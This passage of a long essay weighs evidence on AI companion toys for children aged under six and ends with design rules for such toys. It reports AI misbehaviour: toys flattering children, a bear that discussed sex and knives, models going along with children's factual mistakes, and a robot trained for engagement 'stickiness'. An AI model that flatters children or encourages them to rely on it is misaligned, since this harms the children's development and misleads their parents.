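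These toys made noise without responding to speech. A working AI companion waits for the child to speak, so it may draw more speech from her than they did. It could still reduce how much her parents talk, since they may see no need to answer a question the companion has already answered. But parents in these experiments had set aside time to play, and many families would use a companion while the adults were busy, when there would be less conversation to lose. Researchers could test this by giving the same families an AI toy, a silent bear and a book, and recording who talks to whom.

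Studies of parents' phone use concern what Hirsh-Pasek calls disruption, but they help explain what matters about a device. For *Effects of digital and non-digital parental distraction on parent-child interaction and communication* (2024), Chamam, Forcella and colleagues filmed 50 parents playing with children aged one to three. After five minutes, they asked some parents to fill in a questionnaire on a tablet while continuing to play, gave others the same questionnaire on paper, and let the rest play without one. Among the distracted parents, average sensitivity fell from 4.46 to 3.76 on a five-point scale, and a score for how well parent and child kept an exchange going fell from 4.46 to 3.21.

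Paper was as disruptive as the tablet. With only 16 or 17 pairs in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that children suffer from losing the adult's attention, whatever the adult is looking at. An AI companion's effect may therefore depend on how it affects adults' attention. If the companion occupies a child while her father cooks, and he is then more patient with her at supper, it could do her little or no harm.

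Even brief distractions can interfere with learning. Chamam and colleagues describe an experiment in which parents tried to teach their two-year-olds a new word. Children were less likely to learn it if a 30-second phone call interrupted the lesson.

The longer-term associations with parents' device use are modest. Scimex's *Sorry parents, all that time on your phone may be bad* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Marcelo Toledo-Vargas and colleagues, which pooled 21 studies of nearly 15,000 people. Young children whose parents used devices around them more had slightly worse cognitive and psychosocial outcomes. The University of Wollongong, where Toledo-Vargas works, describes the associations as generally small but consistent. Parents who are stressed or unwell may both use their phones more and have children with more difficulties, so phone use may not explain all of the association.

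### A day's conversation, recorded

In *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk*, Brushe, Haag and colleagues (2024) followed 220 Australian families, recording each child for a 16-hour day every six months between the ages of one and three. The child wore a small recorder in a shirt pocket, and software counted adult words, the child's vocalisations and conversational turns. Researchers listened to the electronic noises to distinguish screens from other sources, such as microwaves.

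*The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development* defines a conversational turn in such recordings as an alternation between adult and child within five seconds. In the study by Brushe and colleagues, children at age three averaged 734 turns and 172 minutes of screen time a day. After adjusting for the mother's education and other family characteristics, the researchers found that each extra minute of screen time was associated with 1.1 fewer turns. They calculate that a child who has an hour of screen time could be missing 68 turns.

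That estimate is too large to be explained only by screen time displacing conversation. If a three-year-old is awake for 12 hours, 734 turns come to about 61 an hour. An hour of screen time can't displace more conversation than that hour would have contained, unless families turn the screen on at their most talkative times. Part of the association probably reflects other differences between families who use screens more and those who use them less.

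The results also depend heavily on the statistical adjustment. More screen time was associated with fewer conversational turns at 12 and 18 months before adjustment, but not from 24 months onward. The pattern almost reversed after adjustment, with no association at 12 months and the strongest at 36. The study gives some reason to expect that devices reduce conversation, but parents can't use it to estimate how much conversation a child would lose during an hour with a talking bear.

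### Half an hour a day

Thirty minutes with an AI companion is about 4 percent of a three-year-old's 12-hour waking day, but it could be about half as long as the time she spends in conversation with adults. If each of her 734 daily turns with adults takes five seconds, which is only a guess, those conversations total about 61 minutes.

How much conversation she loses depends on what she would have been doing instead.

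| What the half hour replaces | Turns lost | Share of the day's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet play on her own | 0 | 0% |
| An average half hour of her day | 31 | 4% |
| Half an hour of steady conversation, such as a bedtime chat | 360 | 49% |

Taken at face value, the estimate from Brushe and colleagues predicts a loss of 34 turns, close to the middle row. The difference between the first and last rows is much larger than any difference a toy's personality could plausibly make. It may therefore matter more when a family uses a companion than how agreeable the companion is.

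If a toy took half an hour from the four hours a day that a toddler spends with her mother, mother and child would still clash about 70 times a day at the average rate that Laible's group observed.

These figures omit turns with other children, which the recorder didn't count, and days away from home, which families didn't record, so a child at nursery has many more exchanges than they show. The assumed half hour of daily use may also be too low. Common Sense Media found that some companions cap free use at 30 hours a month, or about an hour a day. Using the full hour would double the losses in the table, but the cap doesn't show how long children actually play.

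Half an hour with the companion would be a larger share of a younger child's conversation. One-year-olds in the Australian study averaged 369 turns with adults, or about 31 minutes at five seconds each, so the companion would talk with a one-year-old for about as long as all the adults around her combined. The recorder doesn't capture what she communicates by touch and gaze.

Children of the same age also vary widely in how much they talk with adults. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, 84 two-year-olds averaged 829 conversational turns a day, ranging from 100 to 1,721. By the same guess about timing, half an hour with a companion is about a fifth as long as the most talkative child's daily conversation with adults, and more than three times as long as the quietest child's.

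### What a child expects of different people

Roche and colleagues also worry that a child who prefers a patient bot will be unprepared for the "less predictable 2-year-olds in childcare". But they say in the same passage that early exchanges prepare children both for doting parents and for older siblings "who will not bend to their whims". If so, a young child can learn that different people behave differently.

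Research on attachment supports this, because a child's security with her mother only weakly predicts her security with her father. *In Search of the Absent Father* (van IJzendoorn and De Wolff, 1997) pooled studies of both relationships and found a correlation of about 0.17. If half of children were secure with each parent, that correlation would mean that just under 60 percent of those secure with their mothers were also secure with their fathers, compared with just over 40 percent of those insecure with their mothers.

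Some expectations do carry over to new people. Tiffany Field and colleagues (1988) found that babies of depressed mothers were also subdued with a stranger who was not depressed. Martha Pelaez-Nogueras and colleagues (1994) later found that such babies were livelier with their nursery teachers, whom they knew well. One interpretation is that babies expect a stranger to behave like the people they know best, then revise that expectation as they get to know the stranger.

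Ann Bigelow (1998) found a similar pattern for contingency. Babies of four and five months responded most to strangers whose contingency was close to their own mother's, rather than to the most contingent strangers. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a near-perfect responder won't automatically win a baby's attention from her parents. But it also suggests that if a machine became the partner a baby knew best, people might seem oddly slow to her. Half an hour a day with a toy is a much weaker influence, though, than the care the mothers in Bigelow's study had given since birth.

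The children in the University of Washington study went from curiosity to insults within a session, contrary to the fear that older children will prefer the toy. Jason Yip, who directs the group that ran the study, says in UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) that nobody knows how long children will want to play with these toys. Much of the children's annoyance came from the toy's poor listening, however, so a better toy might hold their interest for longer.

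Grindal cites a survey in which 80 percent of teenagers said they put real friends ahead of AI companions, but he argues that preschoolers can't keep the same distance from a machine because they are still working out what is real and what is pretend. That may make a four-year-old more likely to believe the toy is her friend, but it doesn't mean she will expect her classmates to behave like it.

### Grandparents, dolls, pets and imaginary friends

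Children already have partners that indulge them or never answer back. None combines quite the same features as an AI companion.

| Partner | Answers what she says | Usually goes along with her | Has wishes of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indulgent grandmother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doll | No | Yes | No |
| Dog | Partly | Sometimes | Yes |
| Imaginary friend | In her imagination | Often not | Only those she invents |
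| AI companion | Yes | Yes | No |

An indulgent grandmother is the hardest case for critics of always-agreeable companions. She is undoubtedly a social partner and says yes to nearly everything, yet few people think a weekly visit to her damages a child. Suskind could reply that even she gets tired, stops the child from running into the road and has feelings the child can hurt. That is true, but a child who sees her one afternoon a week also spends the other six days with less indulgent people.

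Indulgence seems more worrying when it comes from the people raising the child. In Diana Baumrind's (1967) study of preschoolers and their parents, the children of permissive parents, who made few demands, tended to have less self-control and self-reliance than other children. Her sample was small, and parents may stop making demands of a child who is already difficult. Still, the contrast with grandparents suggests that an agreeable partner is a concern mainly when it makes up a large share of a child's relationships.

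Children have long played with dolls, apparently without harm, which suggests that total compliance does no damage by itself. But a doll also leaves the child to invent its replies, which is why Suskind prefers it. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) makes a similar point with the rule that a good toy is 90 percent kid and 10 percent toy. This is a good objection to a companion that does most of the talking, but it concerns imagination more than social skill, and a companion could follow the rule while still agreeing with everything the child says.

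The apparent harmlessness of pets is weak evidence about whether a companion with no wishes of its own is harmless, because a child has to take account of a pet's wishes. A dog may greet a child with delight whatever she has done, but it also wants to be fed, gets bored with the game and growls if she pulls its tail. A cat walks away when it has had enough.

Grindal argues that children become like their companions, citing an experiment from the early 1930s. The psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald. They ended the experiment after nine months, and Grindal says Donald was by then behaving like a chimpanzee in some ways. Children do copy their playmates, but Donald was one child, and he lived with Gua all day. The case shows that a baby can pick up habits from a nonhuman companion, but not that he then expects people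 to behave like that companion.

Children have complete control over their imaginary friends, yet they often don't make them agreeable. Marjorie Taylor, a University of Oregon psychologist, interviewed many children about their imaginary friends and found that some of these friends refused to share, argued or turned up when nobody wanted them. Having an imaginary friend is common and doesn't appear to harm children's social development. Perhaps children seek out some friction even when they could avoid it. If so, they may tire of a toy that never provides any, or start a fight with it, as some of the older children in Washington did.

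### Children with few people to talk to

Even if a companion displaces some valuable experience, the child's other relationships may make up for it. Children without siblings provide a rough test, because they miss years of quarrels over toys at home. In *Playing Well with Others in Kindergarten* (2004), Douglas Downey and Dennis Condron compared about 20,000 American kindergartners and found that teachers rated the social skills of children without siblings somewhat lower than those of children with siblings. But Donna Bobbitt-Zeher and Downey (2013) found that, among adolescents, classmates were equally likely to name either group as friends.

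These were different children, and being popular is not the same as being socially skilled. One-child families may also differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. Still, the findings suggest that growing up without siblings, a large source of friction in early childhood, has a small effect that school friendships can largely make up for. Half an hour a day with a toy removes far less friction than not having a brother or sister.

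Other relationships can compensate only if the child has them. Isabelle Hau, who directs the Stanford Accelerator for Learning, told the Brookings webinar that children's networks were shrinking before AI arrived, as families had fewer children and moved further from relatives. Suskind worries especially about inequality. In Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide*, she compares AI toys and tutors to processed food, a cheap and convenient substitute that could crowd out what children need. She predicts some parents will have time to give their children a low-tech childhood, while other children "will get the artificial replacement".

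The two-year-old with 100 turns a day is a difficult case because she has the least conversation to lose, but a companion is also most likely to shape her expectations. If it replaced an average half hour of her day, she would lose only about four turns, and she might even gain useful practice if she could make herself understood. But the companion would then supply most of her conversation, and few other people would be around to correct what it taught her about how partners behave. If the adults also responded to its chatter by talking to her less, as the parents in Sosa's experiment did during play, she could lose much of the human conversation she had.

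The extreme case is the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the Romanian orphanage research that Roche and colleagues cite. In 2000, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and their colleagues began studying 136 children aged about 6 to 31 months who lived in institutions. They randomly assigned half to foster families and half to care as usual, though many in the second group later left the institutions too. They also followed children from the same city who had always lived with their families.

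| | Care as usual | Foster care | Always with family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ at 54 months | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| Securely attached at 42 months | 18% | 49% | 65% |

Because the researchers assigned the children at random, the differences between the first two groups are strong evidence that family care itself helped. Children who moved to foster families before age two were more likely to become securely attached than those who moved later.

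The study is strong evidence that small children need dependable people, but it doesn't support the emphasis on friction. Children in the institutions already faced plenty of friction, because they shared rooms, toys and overstretched staff with many others and often had to wait or go without. They lacked an adult who knew them and reliably responded to them. If anything, the study is a reason not to deliberately disappoint a child who already has too little responsive care.

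It also doesn't show whether a talking toy would be better than nothing in such a place. A four-year-old with few adults to talk to might learn some words from it. But the toy couldn't pick her up when she fell, and an underfunded institution might see it as a reason to hire fewer staff.

### How well each premise holds up

The table separates displacement from changed expectations, because the evidence for them differs.

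| Premise | Birth to three | Three to six |
|---|---|---|
| The child takes the companion as a social partner | Partly supported, since babies respond socially to machines | Partly supported, though many children know it is a machine |
| It offers little disagreement, few limits and little repair | Mostly true, but a baby says little that a toy could agree with | True of disagreement and limits, though current toys misunderstand often |
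| Children need these experiences | Well supported for recovering from mismatches, not for adding more | Plausible for conflict, with no known minimum |
| The companion displaces them | Plausible, and half an hour is a large dose of talk | Depends mostly on what the half hour replaces |
| It changes what the child expects of people | Unlikely unless it becomes a main partner | Possible but untested |
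| Other relationships do not make up for it | Doubtful for most children, likely for those with little responsive care | Doubtful for most children, more likely for those with few people to talk to |

The argument probably fails at its last premise for a child who has attentive adults, some playmates and half an hour a day with a companion. Suskind herself says that 10 minutes with an AI toy will not ruin a child's future. The argument is much stronger for a child who spends hours a day with a companion or has few other people to talk to, though nobody has yet studied such children.

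The companion's agreeableness matters less for babies than critics imply. A one-year-old has no opinions to flatter, so the main danger is that the companion displaces time with people. A four-year-old makes demands, insults her brother and asks whether her drawing is the best in the world, so the companion's answers could matter, especially if she hears them every day and few people answer her differently.

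## Whether, at what age and in what role a companion should be offered

The first clause of a character specification for an AI companion should state the companion's intended ages and role, because most of the later rules depend on both. Guidance on correcting a false belief is no use for a ten-month-old, and a device that only asks questions about stories will seldom need a rule for responding to a child who says "I love you". A maker who thinks carefully about this clause may also conclude that some children should not have a companion at all.

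### No companion below a certain age

Common Sense Media advises parents not to give AI toys to children aged five or under, and to be extremely cautious up to age 12. The Canadian Paediatric Society's advice also covers preschoolers, while the scientists' statement of September 2025 covers children only up to age three. *Generation AI* (2026), from ZERO TO THREE, a US non-profit for babies and toddlers, sets no age limit. It argues that AI may imitate responsiveness but can't provide empathy, and that devices for children may displace play and time with caregivers. The organisation considers tools for adults more promising, such as personalised guidance for parents or help with a nursery teacher's planning. These tools avoid most questions about a companion's character, but they help a child only if the adult spends the saved time with her.

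The case for an age limit is strongest under three, when a device picks up little of what a child communicates and could take up a large share of her day's conversation. She also loses little by waiting, since no study shows that a companion gives a baby anything she couldn't get from a parent and a book.

The case against offering a companion is weaker from three to five, when children can learn from a machine and the feared effects on their expectations of people are untested. A limit at six is therefore a precaution, and nothing suggests that the risk changes on a child's sixth birthday. A five-year-old with a language delay may need the protection meant for a three-year-old. But parents can easily apply an age limit in a shop, where they can't test how a boxed toy bear will respond to a child who says she is sad.

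### Learning tools but no simulated friends

Hirsh-Pasek's proposal to judge social companions separately from learning products would allow some AI for preschoolers. The best evidence for it is the experiment in which a smart speaker's questions helped children understand a story about as much as an adult's did. In her interview with Spichak, Suskind gives another example, saying studies have found that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot, but that they still have to learn to read in front of people.

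A learning tool can have a task with a clear end, such as reading a book with a child. It can read a page, ask why a bear in the story is hiding, wait for an answer and stop at the end of the book. It can do this without saying that it missed the child or asking about her day. Conversation with a simulated friend has no such stopping point, and the friend's maker may count a longer conversation as a success.

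However, the maker's choice of role doesn't determine how a child sees the device. Most of the children in the 2021 voice-assistant study thought the device could be a friend, although companies sell such assistants mainly as tools. A tutor can also displace conversation, or flatter a child by saying "Amazing!" after every wrong answer. And a maker could relabel almost any talking bear as a tutor by adding an alphabet game, so a useful definition has to depend on what the product does.

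### An adult nearby and a label on the box

Goodacre and Gibson, who ran the Cambridge study of Gabbo, would permit AI toys under stricter conditions. CHIA, the Cambridge centre that Gibson co-directs, lists their recommendations in *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). They want clearer regulation, transparent privacy policies and labels that help families judge whether a toy is suitable. They also advise keeping the toys in shared family spaces, where parents can monitor the conversation.

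An adult within earshot can comfort a child when the toy fails to. A father who hears his child say "I'm sad" and the toy cheerfully change the subject can ask what happened. But many parents will want the toy when they are busy, and being in the room doesn't guarantee that they will talk. The parents in Sosa's experiment sat with their babies and still said less when the toys were electronic. Gabbo also coped badly when more than one person was playing, so the recommended use, with an adult joining in, is among the hardest for current technology to support.

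Goodacre told Spichak that the labels should cover training data, guardrails and the underlying model, much as a nutrition label lists ingredients. She also wants tighter rules on advertising. But few parents could predict a toy's behaviour from the name of its language model, and a software update could make the label out of date. Test results would be more useful, such as how often the toy understood three-year-olds or how often it praised an unkind act, provided that someone repeated the tests after each major update.

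### Companions built on developmental principles

Some designers propose building better companions. *DINOCOMPANION* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a dinosaur-shaped robot based on attachment theory. It has a camera, so it can use a child's face as well as her words. The researchers drew on recordings of 128 pairs of caregivers and children aged 2 to 10. In their sample conversation, the robot plays the part of Harry Potter for a six-year-old daunted by a puzzle. It suggests looking for the edge pieces and reminds the child of finishing another puzzle step by step. This is good teaching because the suggestion is specific and the praise is about how the child worked.

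For the training, annotators gave possible replies a preference score from 1 to 7 and a risk score from 0 to 4. The model learns to favour replies with a high value of

preference − λ₀ × (1 + *u*) × risk

where λ₀ is the basic weight on risk and *u* is the model's uncertainty. Take λ₀ as 0.45, the researchers' starting value. Suppose a lively reply scores 6 for preference and 2 for risk, and a duller one scores 5 and 0. When *u* is 0, the lively reply wins by 5.1 to 5. When *u* is 1, the lively reply drops to 4.2 and the duller one wins. Becoming more cautious when unsure is a sensible rule for any device that often misunderstands children.

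The training goal is less reassuring. Wang and colleagues describe it as maximising engagement with a penalty for risk, and they say in their design notes that they aim for "strong stickiness". A sensitive caregiver sometimes wants a child to go and play with somebody else, but the formula would reward a reply that encouraged this only if the annotators preferred it.

The researchers also built a benchmark of ten skills related to attachment, such as comforting a child and encouraging her to explore. Their model scored 57 percent, compared with 53 percent for the best commercial model they tested, which is now well out of date. Child development experts averaged 72 percent on a sample of the tasks. When the researchers removed the risk penalty, the model's average rose to 60 percent but its ability to detect risks collapsed, so a higher average doesn't mean a safer companion. The paper reports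 no trial of whether the robot benefited children's development.

Attachment theory is also an odd basis for designing a toy. A frightened child runs to her mother partly because her mother can pick her up and deal with whatever frightened her. A robot can copy the soothing words but can't protect her. If she went to the robot first, she might go to her parents less, which would be bad even if the robot passed every test. The robot also looks for signs of insecure attachment in what caregivers say. Even trained observers' ratings of a mother's sensitivity predict attachment only weakly, so parents should be wary of a toy that looks for these signs in short clips.

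Kurian (2025), in *Designing Child-Friendly AI Interfaces*, draws design ideas from 52 Disney films, about 70 hours of footage. Her recommendations include a predictable structure, support for imaginative play, and the persona of an encouraging, humble sidekick who learns by trial and error. Such a sidekick could be wrong without breaking character, and would have less reason to pose as an authority on whether a drawing is good. Support for pretend play would have helped Gabbo respond to the imaginary present.

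Kurian leaves testing with children to future work, and the films are limited evidence. They show how to make a character's feelings clear to a child who is watching, but films don't respond to the child. The bold emotional expressions Kurian recommends would help a three-year-old understand the device, but they would also make it harder for the child to believe that it feels nothing.

### Combining age and role

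A maker can combine parts of these positions. For children under three, the evidence favours offering no companion and designing any AI tool for the adults. From three to five, the most defensible product is a learning tool with a specific task, used for short periods with an adult within earshot. It could borrow DinoCompanion's puzzle-solving manner or the humility of Kurian's sidekick without claiming to be a friend.

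A device should not be offered as a friend, because friendship adds risk for little known benefit, although nobody has proved it harmful. The measured gains, such as better understanding of a story, came from devices with a task to do. Most of the untested risks come from companionship. Rules for how the device behaves still matter, because some companies will sell artificial friends anyway and some children will befriend a reading tool.

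### Company age limits

Companies that supply language models mostly don't intend small children to use them directly. In 2025, OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's set one of 18 for its Claude apps. Google had begun to open its Gemini app to children under 13 through accounts that parents manage, but its terms barred developers from using Gemini in services aimed at under-18s. Anthropic allowed developers to build products for minors if they added safeguards such as content filters.

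An app's age limit applies to the person who signs up. When a three-year-old talks to a toy bear, the toy maker holds the account with the model's developer, so the child can use a model whose own app she is too young to use. Curio, which uses OpenAI's models, has sold its toys for children aged three and up. Mattel was more cautious and said in late 2025 that its first products with OpenAI would be for families and older customers.

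A model's developer can still act against a toy maker. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access in November 2025 after PIRG published tests in which the Kumma bear talked about sex and knives. But a developer may never hear about a less scandalous problem, such as a bear that overpraises every drawing. OpenAI does now have a head of child development, Allison Mishkin, who spoke at a ZERO TO THREE and Brookings symposium in September 2026.

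### Laws in force and on the way

Several new laws cover AI toys or chatbots for minors, but most have yet to take effect.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires or forbids | Does it cover agreeableness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | Since November 2025 | Companies must look for signs of suicidal thoughts | No |
| California's SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Tell known minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, block sexually explicit material | No |
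| New York's law on unsafe features | From January 2027 | No claimed feelings or relationships for minors, among other limits | Yes, it bans flattery and sycophancy |
| California's toy ban | January 2027 to January 2031 | No making or selling of toys with companion chatbots | No |
| New York's toy ban | February 2027 to February 2032 | Much the same | No |
| California's Adam's Law | Main duties from July 2027 | Time limits, parental controls, no claims of feeling | Yes, it covers disproportionate praise |
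| US GUARD Act | Proposed in 2025 | No AI companions for minors | No |
| EU AI Act | In stages | No harmful manipulation that exploits a person's age | Only in extreme cases |

California's current rules for minors may lapse for a few months. Adam's Law deletes the parts of SB 243 that protect users a company knows to be minors. Californian laws usually take effect on 1 January, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from a site that tracks legislation, sets no later date for the deletion. The main replacement duties don't begin until 1 July.

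### The bans on AI toys

The two state bans go well beyond the age limits that child development experts recommend. California's covers toys for children under 16 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). New York's, which the governor signed on 24 November, uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which covers products for children aged 12 or younger. King's *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (2026) links the New York ban to safety concerns about some of the conversations children have had with such toys. Senator Steve Padilla's office justifies the Californian ban by citing toys that talked in depth about sex (*First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*). These concerns apply to a ten-year-old as much as to a toddler, which helps explain the high age limits.

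Neither ban sets rules for how a toy should behave, so a companion that disagreed thoughtfully would be as illegal as one that flattered. California's definition does resemble Hirsh-Pasek's distinction, because it covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A toy that only discussed the book in front of it might therefore remain legal.

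The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that the bill could also apply to tutoring tools, but it was criticising a version that covered products for anyone under 18. The final law is narrower and covers only physical products, so it doesn't apply to a tutoring website or to an app with a cartoon bear that talks exactly like a banned toy.

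The Reason Foundation's other objection, that a temporary ban only postpones the question of how to regulate these toys, is harder to answer. A pause could be useful if researchers spent it finding out how companions affect children, but neither state's law requires or funds any research. Neither law forbids families to keep using toys they already own, so researchers could start by studying those.

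### Federal and European rules

The GUARD Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US Senate, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require AI systems to disclose that they are not human, according to Brookings. A separate federal bill deals with AI toys, and a Maryland bill to regulate them died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

Brookings also says that the EU's AI Act bans "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children". The Act's own wording is more general, prohibiting AI that exploits people's vulnerability, including their age, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a toy that talked a child into lighting matches, but almost certainly not one that praised every drawing. The Act has stricter duties for high-risk systems, including some in education, but the EU has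 postponed those to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU's new toy safety regulation, which mostly applies from August 2030, requires makers to consider children's mental health when they assess a toy's risks, but it sets no rule on praise or disagreement.

### Laws against flattery

In 2025, the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 1064* named sycophancy, the tendency to appease users, as a key concern. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying he wanted to protect children without effectively banning the technology. The next year he signed a less strict bill, Adam's Law. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

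Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This ties praise to what the child has done, so it is close to a rule that evaluation must be contingent. Calling a hurried scribble the best drawing in the world would probably break it, while "You used a lot of blue" would not. The law also requires companies to prevent chatbots from encouraging a child to hurt others or to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and from discouraging the child from taking breaks.

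Some of the law's other limits suit teenagers better than preschoolers. By default, a child can chat for an hour at a time and two hours a day, though a parent can change both limits. The average three-year-old in the Australian recordings may have spent only about an hour, half the daily limit, in conversation with adults. The law also requires regular reminders, in language suited to a child, that the chatbot is AI, but a three-year-old may not understand them however simple the words are.

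New York's law is stricter and less precise. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans any output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither term. If a girl complains about her brother and the companion agrees that he is horrible, New York's ban on sycophancy would probably cover the reply, but California's clause might not, because the reply isn't praise. The state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, as Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*.

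Parts of the New York law could make a companion worse at talking to small children. The law forbids a chatbot from suggesting that it is a real or fictional character who is human or alive. Read literally, that would stop a companion from playing a shopkeeper who has run out of bananas, and DinoCompanion from playing Harry Potter. The law also bans statements framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. A companion could still say that hitting hurts the cat, but "I don't think you should do that" might be illegal. The companion also can't use personal information from an earlier session. This makes it harder to simulate a friendship, but the companion may also repeat a mistake about the child's life after being corrected.

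The Business Council of New York State, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, said that the bill would effectively ban minors from using essential tools. Its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, argued that restrictions would hurt poorer pupils who use AI in place of a private tutor. The law does not ban tutoring, and a chatbot can explain subtraction without flattering the pupil. But the law forbids a chatbot to imply that it has a professional relationship with a minor or is an authority figure, so a company would have to be careful about calling its product a teacher.

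Both laws restrict undeserved approval without requiring useful feedback. A companion that never praised a child, or that constantly scolded her, could comply with either law if it avoided the other behaviour the law bans.

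## A character specification for AI companions, rule by rule

AI should not act as a companion to children under three, because the toy would understand little of what they communicate and could displace much of their conversation with people, with no known benefit. The rules below would also be useless to a one-year-old, because they rely on a child who can say that the toy misheard, follow a short reason or go and find an adult.

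For children aged three to six, a learning tool with a specific task is still the most defensible product. The nine rules here apply both to such tools and to toys sold as friends, since children befriend both. Nobody has tested whether following any of the rules changes how preschoolers get on with people, so each rule draws on research about parents, teachers, robots or older children. Most proposals for protecting children from AI are also untested. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and under-18s and found that researchers had proposed safeguards for most of the risks but built few of them and evaluated even fewer.

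### Answer what the child said, and leave pauses

The companion should reply to the child's last remark in a sentence or two and then stop. If a four-year-old says "The dinosaur's in hospital", the companion could ask what happened to him. If she then bends over the dinosaur and mutters, the companion should stay silent until she speaks to it again.

Good evidence supports having the companion answer the child, because children do better with responsive adults. Answering also makes a toy easier to befriend, since the review *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* found that children feel closer to responsive robots and trust them more.

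The case for pauses is less direct. Research on babies doesn't identify an ideal response rate, but an experiment with children aged 8 to 10 tested what happens when a robot interrupts them. In *Calling for Backup* (Parreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2026), a robot asked the children which video they had liked most. For about half of them, a hidden operator made the robot move on to its next question before they had finished. Of the 25 interrupted children whose reactions the researchers analysed, 21 dropped their answer and took up the new question without mentioning the interruption. Only two finished what they were saying. A maker that relies on complaints may therefore never learn that its toy interrupts children.

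Silence can confuse a child too. Dangol and colleagues describe a girl called Nina who asked a toy for a story, heard nothing, shook it and said, "Are you awake now?" A small light that stays on while the toy is listening would show her that it is awake without filling the pause.

### Admit mishearing and try again

When the software is unsure of a word, the companion should say so and offer its best guess: "I didn't catch that. Did you say bear?" The child then only has to say yes or no. After a second failure, it should stop asking and suggest getting a grown-up to help.

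The robot in Parreira's experiment also failed to understand a request three times in a row, each time replying "Sorry I do not understand". By the third failure, frustration was the children's most common emotion, and more of them had begun to ignore the robot or look for the researcher, although the whole episode lasted only about 36 seconds on average. This is decent evidence that repeated failure frustrates children, but the limit of two attempts is a judgement. Nobody compared the bare apology with a guess at the request, which gives a child more to respond to.

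When the companion is unsure what a child said, it should favour the more serious interpretation. If the software can't distinguish "I'm sad" from "I'm Sam", asking an unnecessary question about feelings does less harm than cheerfully changing the subject.

### Stay with a sad child briefly, then bring in an adult

If a child says "I'm sad", the companion might reply, "That sounds hard. Do you want to tell me what happened?" If she explains that her tower fell, it can acknowledge that she had worked hard on it and ask who could give her a cuddle. It should be ready to suggest more than one person, because the nearest grown-up may be the reason she is upset. The University of Cambridge researchers urge makers to consult safeguarding specialists before releasing a toy. The clearest reason to do so is that a child might tell her bear that somebody hurt her.

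It is very well established that young children need comfort from people they trust. Any rule for how long a toy should talk before suggesting that a child go to such a person is a guess, though two or three replies seem enough to show the child she was heard. Makers can't assume that a language model will suggest this without being told to. Saha and colleagues cite tests in which companion chatbots directed teenagers in simulated crises to suitable help only 10 percent of the time.

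Children may need little persuading to confront a companion that treats them badly or to ask someone for help. One of the unfinished comics in Dangol's study showed a toy calling a child a cry baby. A girl called Sofia finished it by having the child confront the toy and, when that failed, ask her sister for help.

### Disagree plainly and kindly about facts and harm

If a child says that penguins are fish, the companion can agree that they swim like fish and then say that they are birds, because they have feathers. If she is about to share her chocolate with the dog, the companion should correct her first: "No, chocolate makes dogs ill. Let's ask a grown-up what he can eat."

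Experiments with preschoolers support this rule fairly well. The children learned more from selective praise than from constant praise, and they preferred informants who had been right before. But the experiments lasted only minutes, and the praise and information came from people rather than AI companions.

Language models may need extra training to follow the rule. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, tested three small Chinese-language models on 182 therapy conversations in which an autistic child had made a factual mistake or dodged the question. Another model wrote the child's lines to prompt the tested models to go along with the mistake or evasion. The tested models avoided going along only 27 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the model and the judge. After training on pairs of replies that differed in only a few words, one sycophantic and one not, they avoided it 91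 percent of the time on average.

A toy maker could borrow the half of this test that concerns factual mistakes. In the other half, the model fails if it follows a child who changes the subject. That makes sense in structured therapy, but in play the child should usually choose the subject.

### Hold a limit when the child protests

If a father has set the companion to read one story at bedtime and his son demands another, the companion can say, "It sounds like you really want another story. Tonight it's one story, but you can choose tomorrow's now." If the boy protests, it should repeat a shorter version of the answer in the same tone. After that it can stay quiet.

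The developmental evidence is modest, because it comes mainly from the finding that conflicts involving toddlers in secure relationships included more reasoning and compromise. The safety evidence is better, since testers have shown that some toys refuse less reliably as conversations get longer. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark for replies to children aged 7 to 11, penalises refusals that don't explain why, offer a safe alternative or guide the child to a next step. Refusals for four-year-olds need the same elements, in fewer words.

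A companion should set only a few limits, covering danger, cruelty, the parents' own rules and the end of the session. Refusing to let a child make a dragon purple, for example, would serve no purpose.

### Join pretend play without claiming real feelings

If a child hands the companion an imaginary present, it can say the present is heavy and ask what is inside. If she casts it as a crying baby, it can wail. If she stops and asks whether it is really sad, it should leave the game at once and say, "No, I was pretending. I'm a toy, so I don't get sad." Then it can ask her whether the baby should stop crying.

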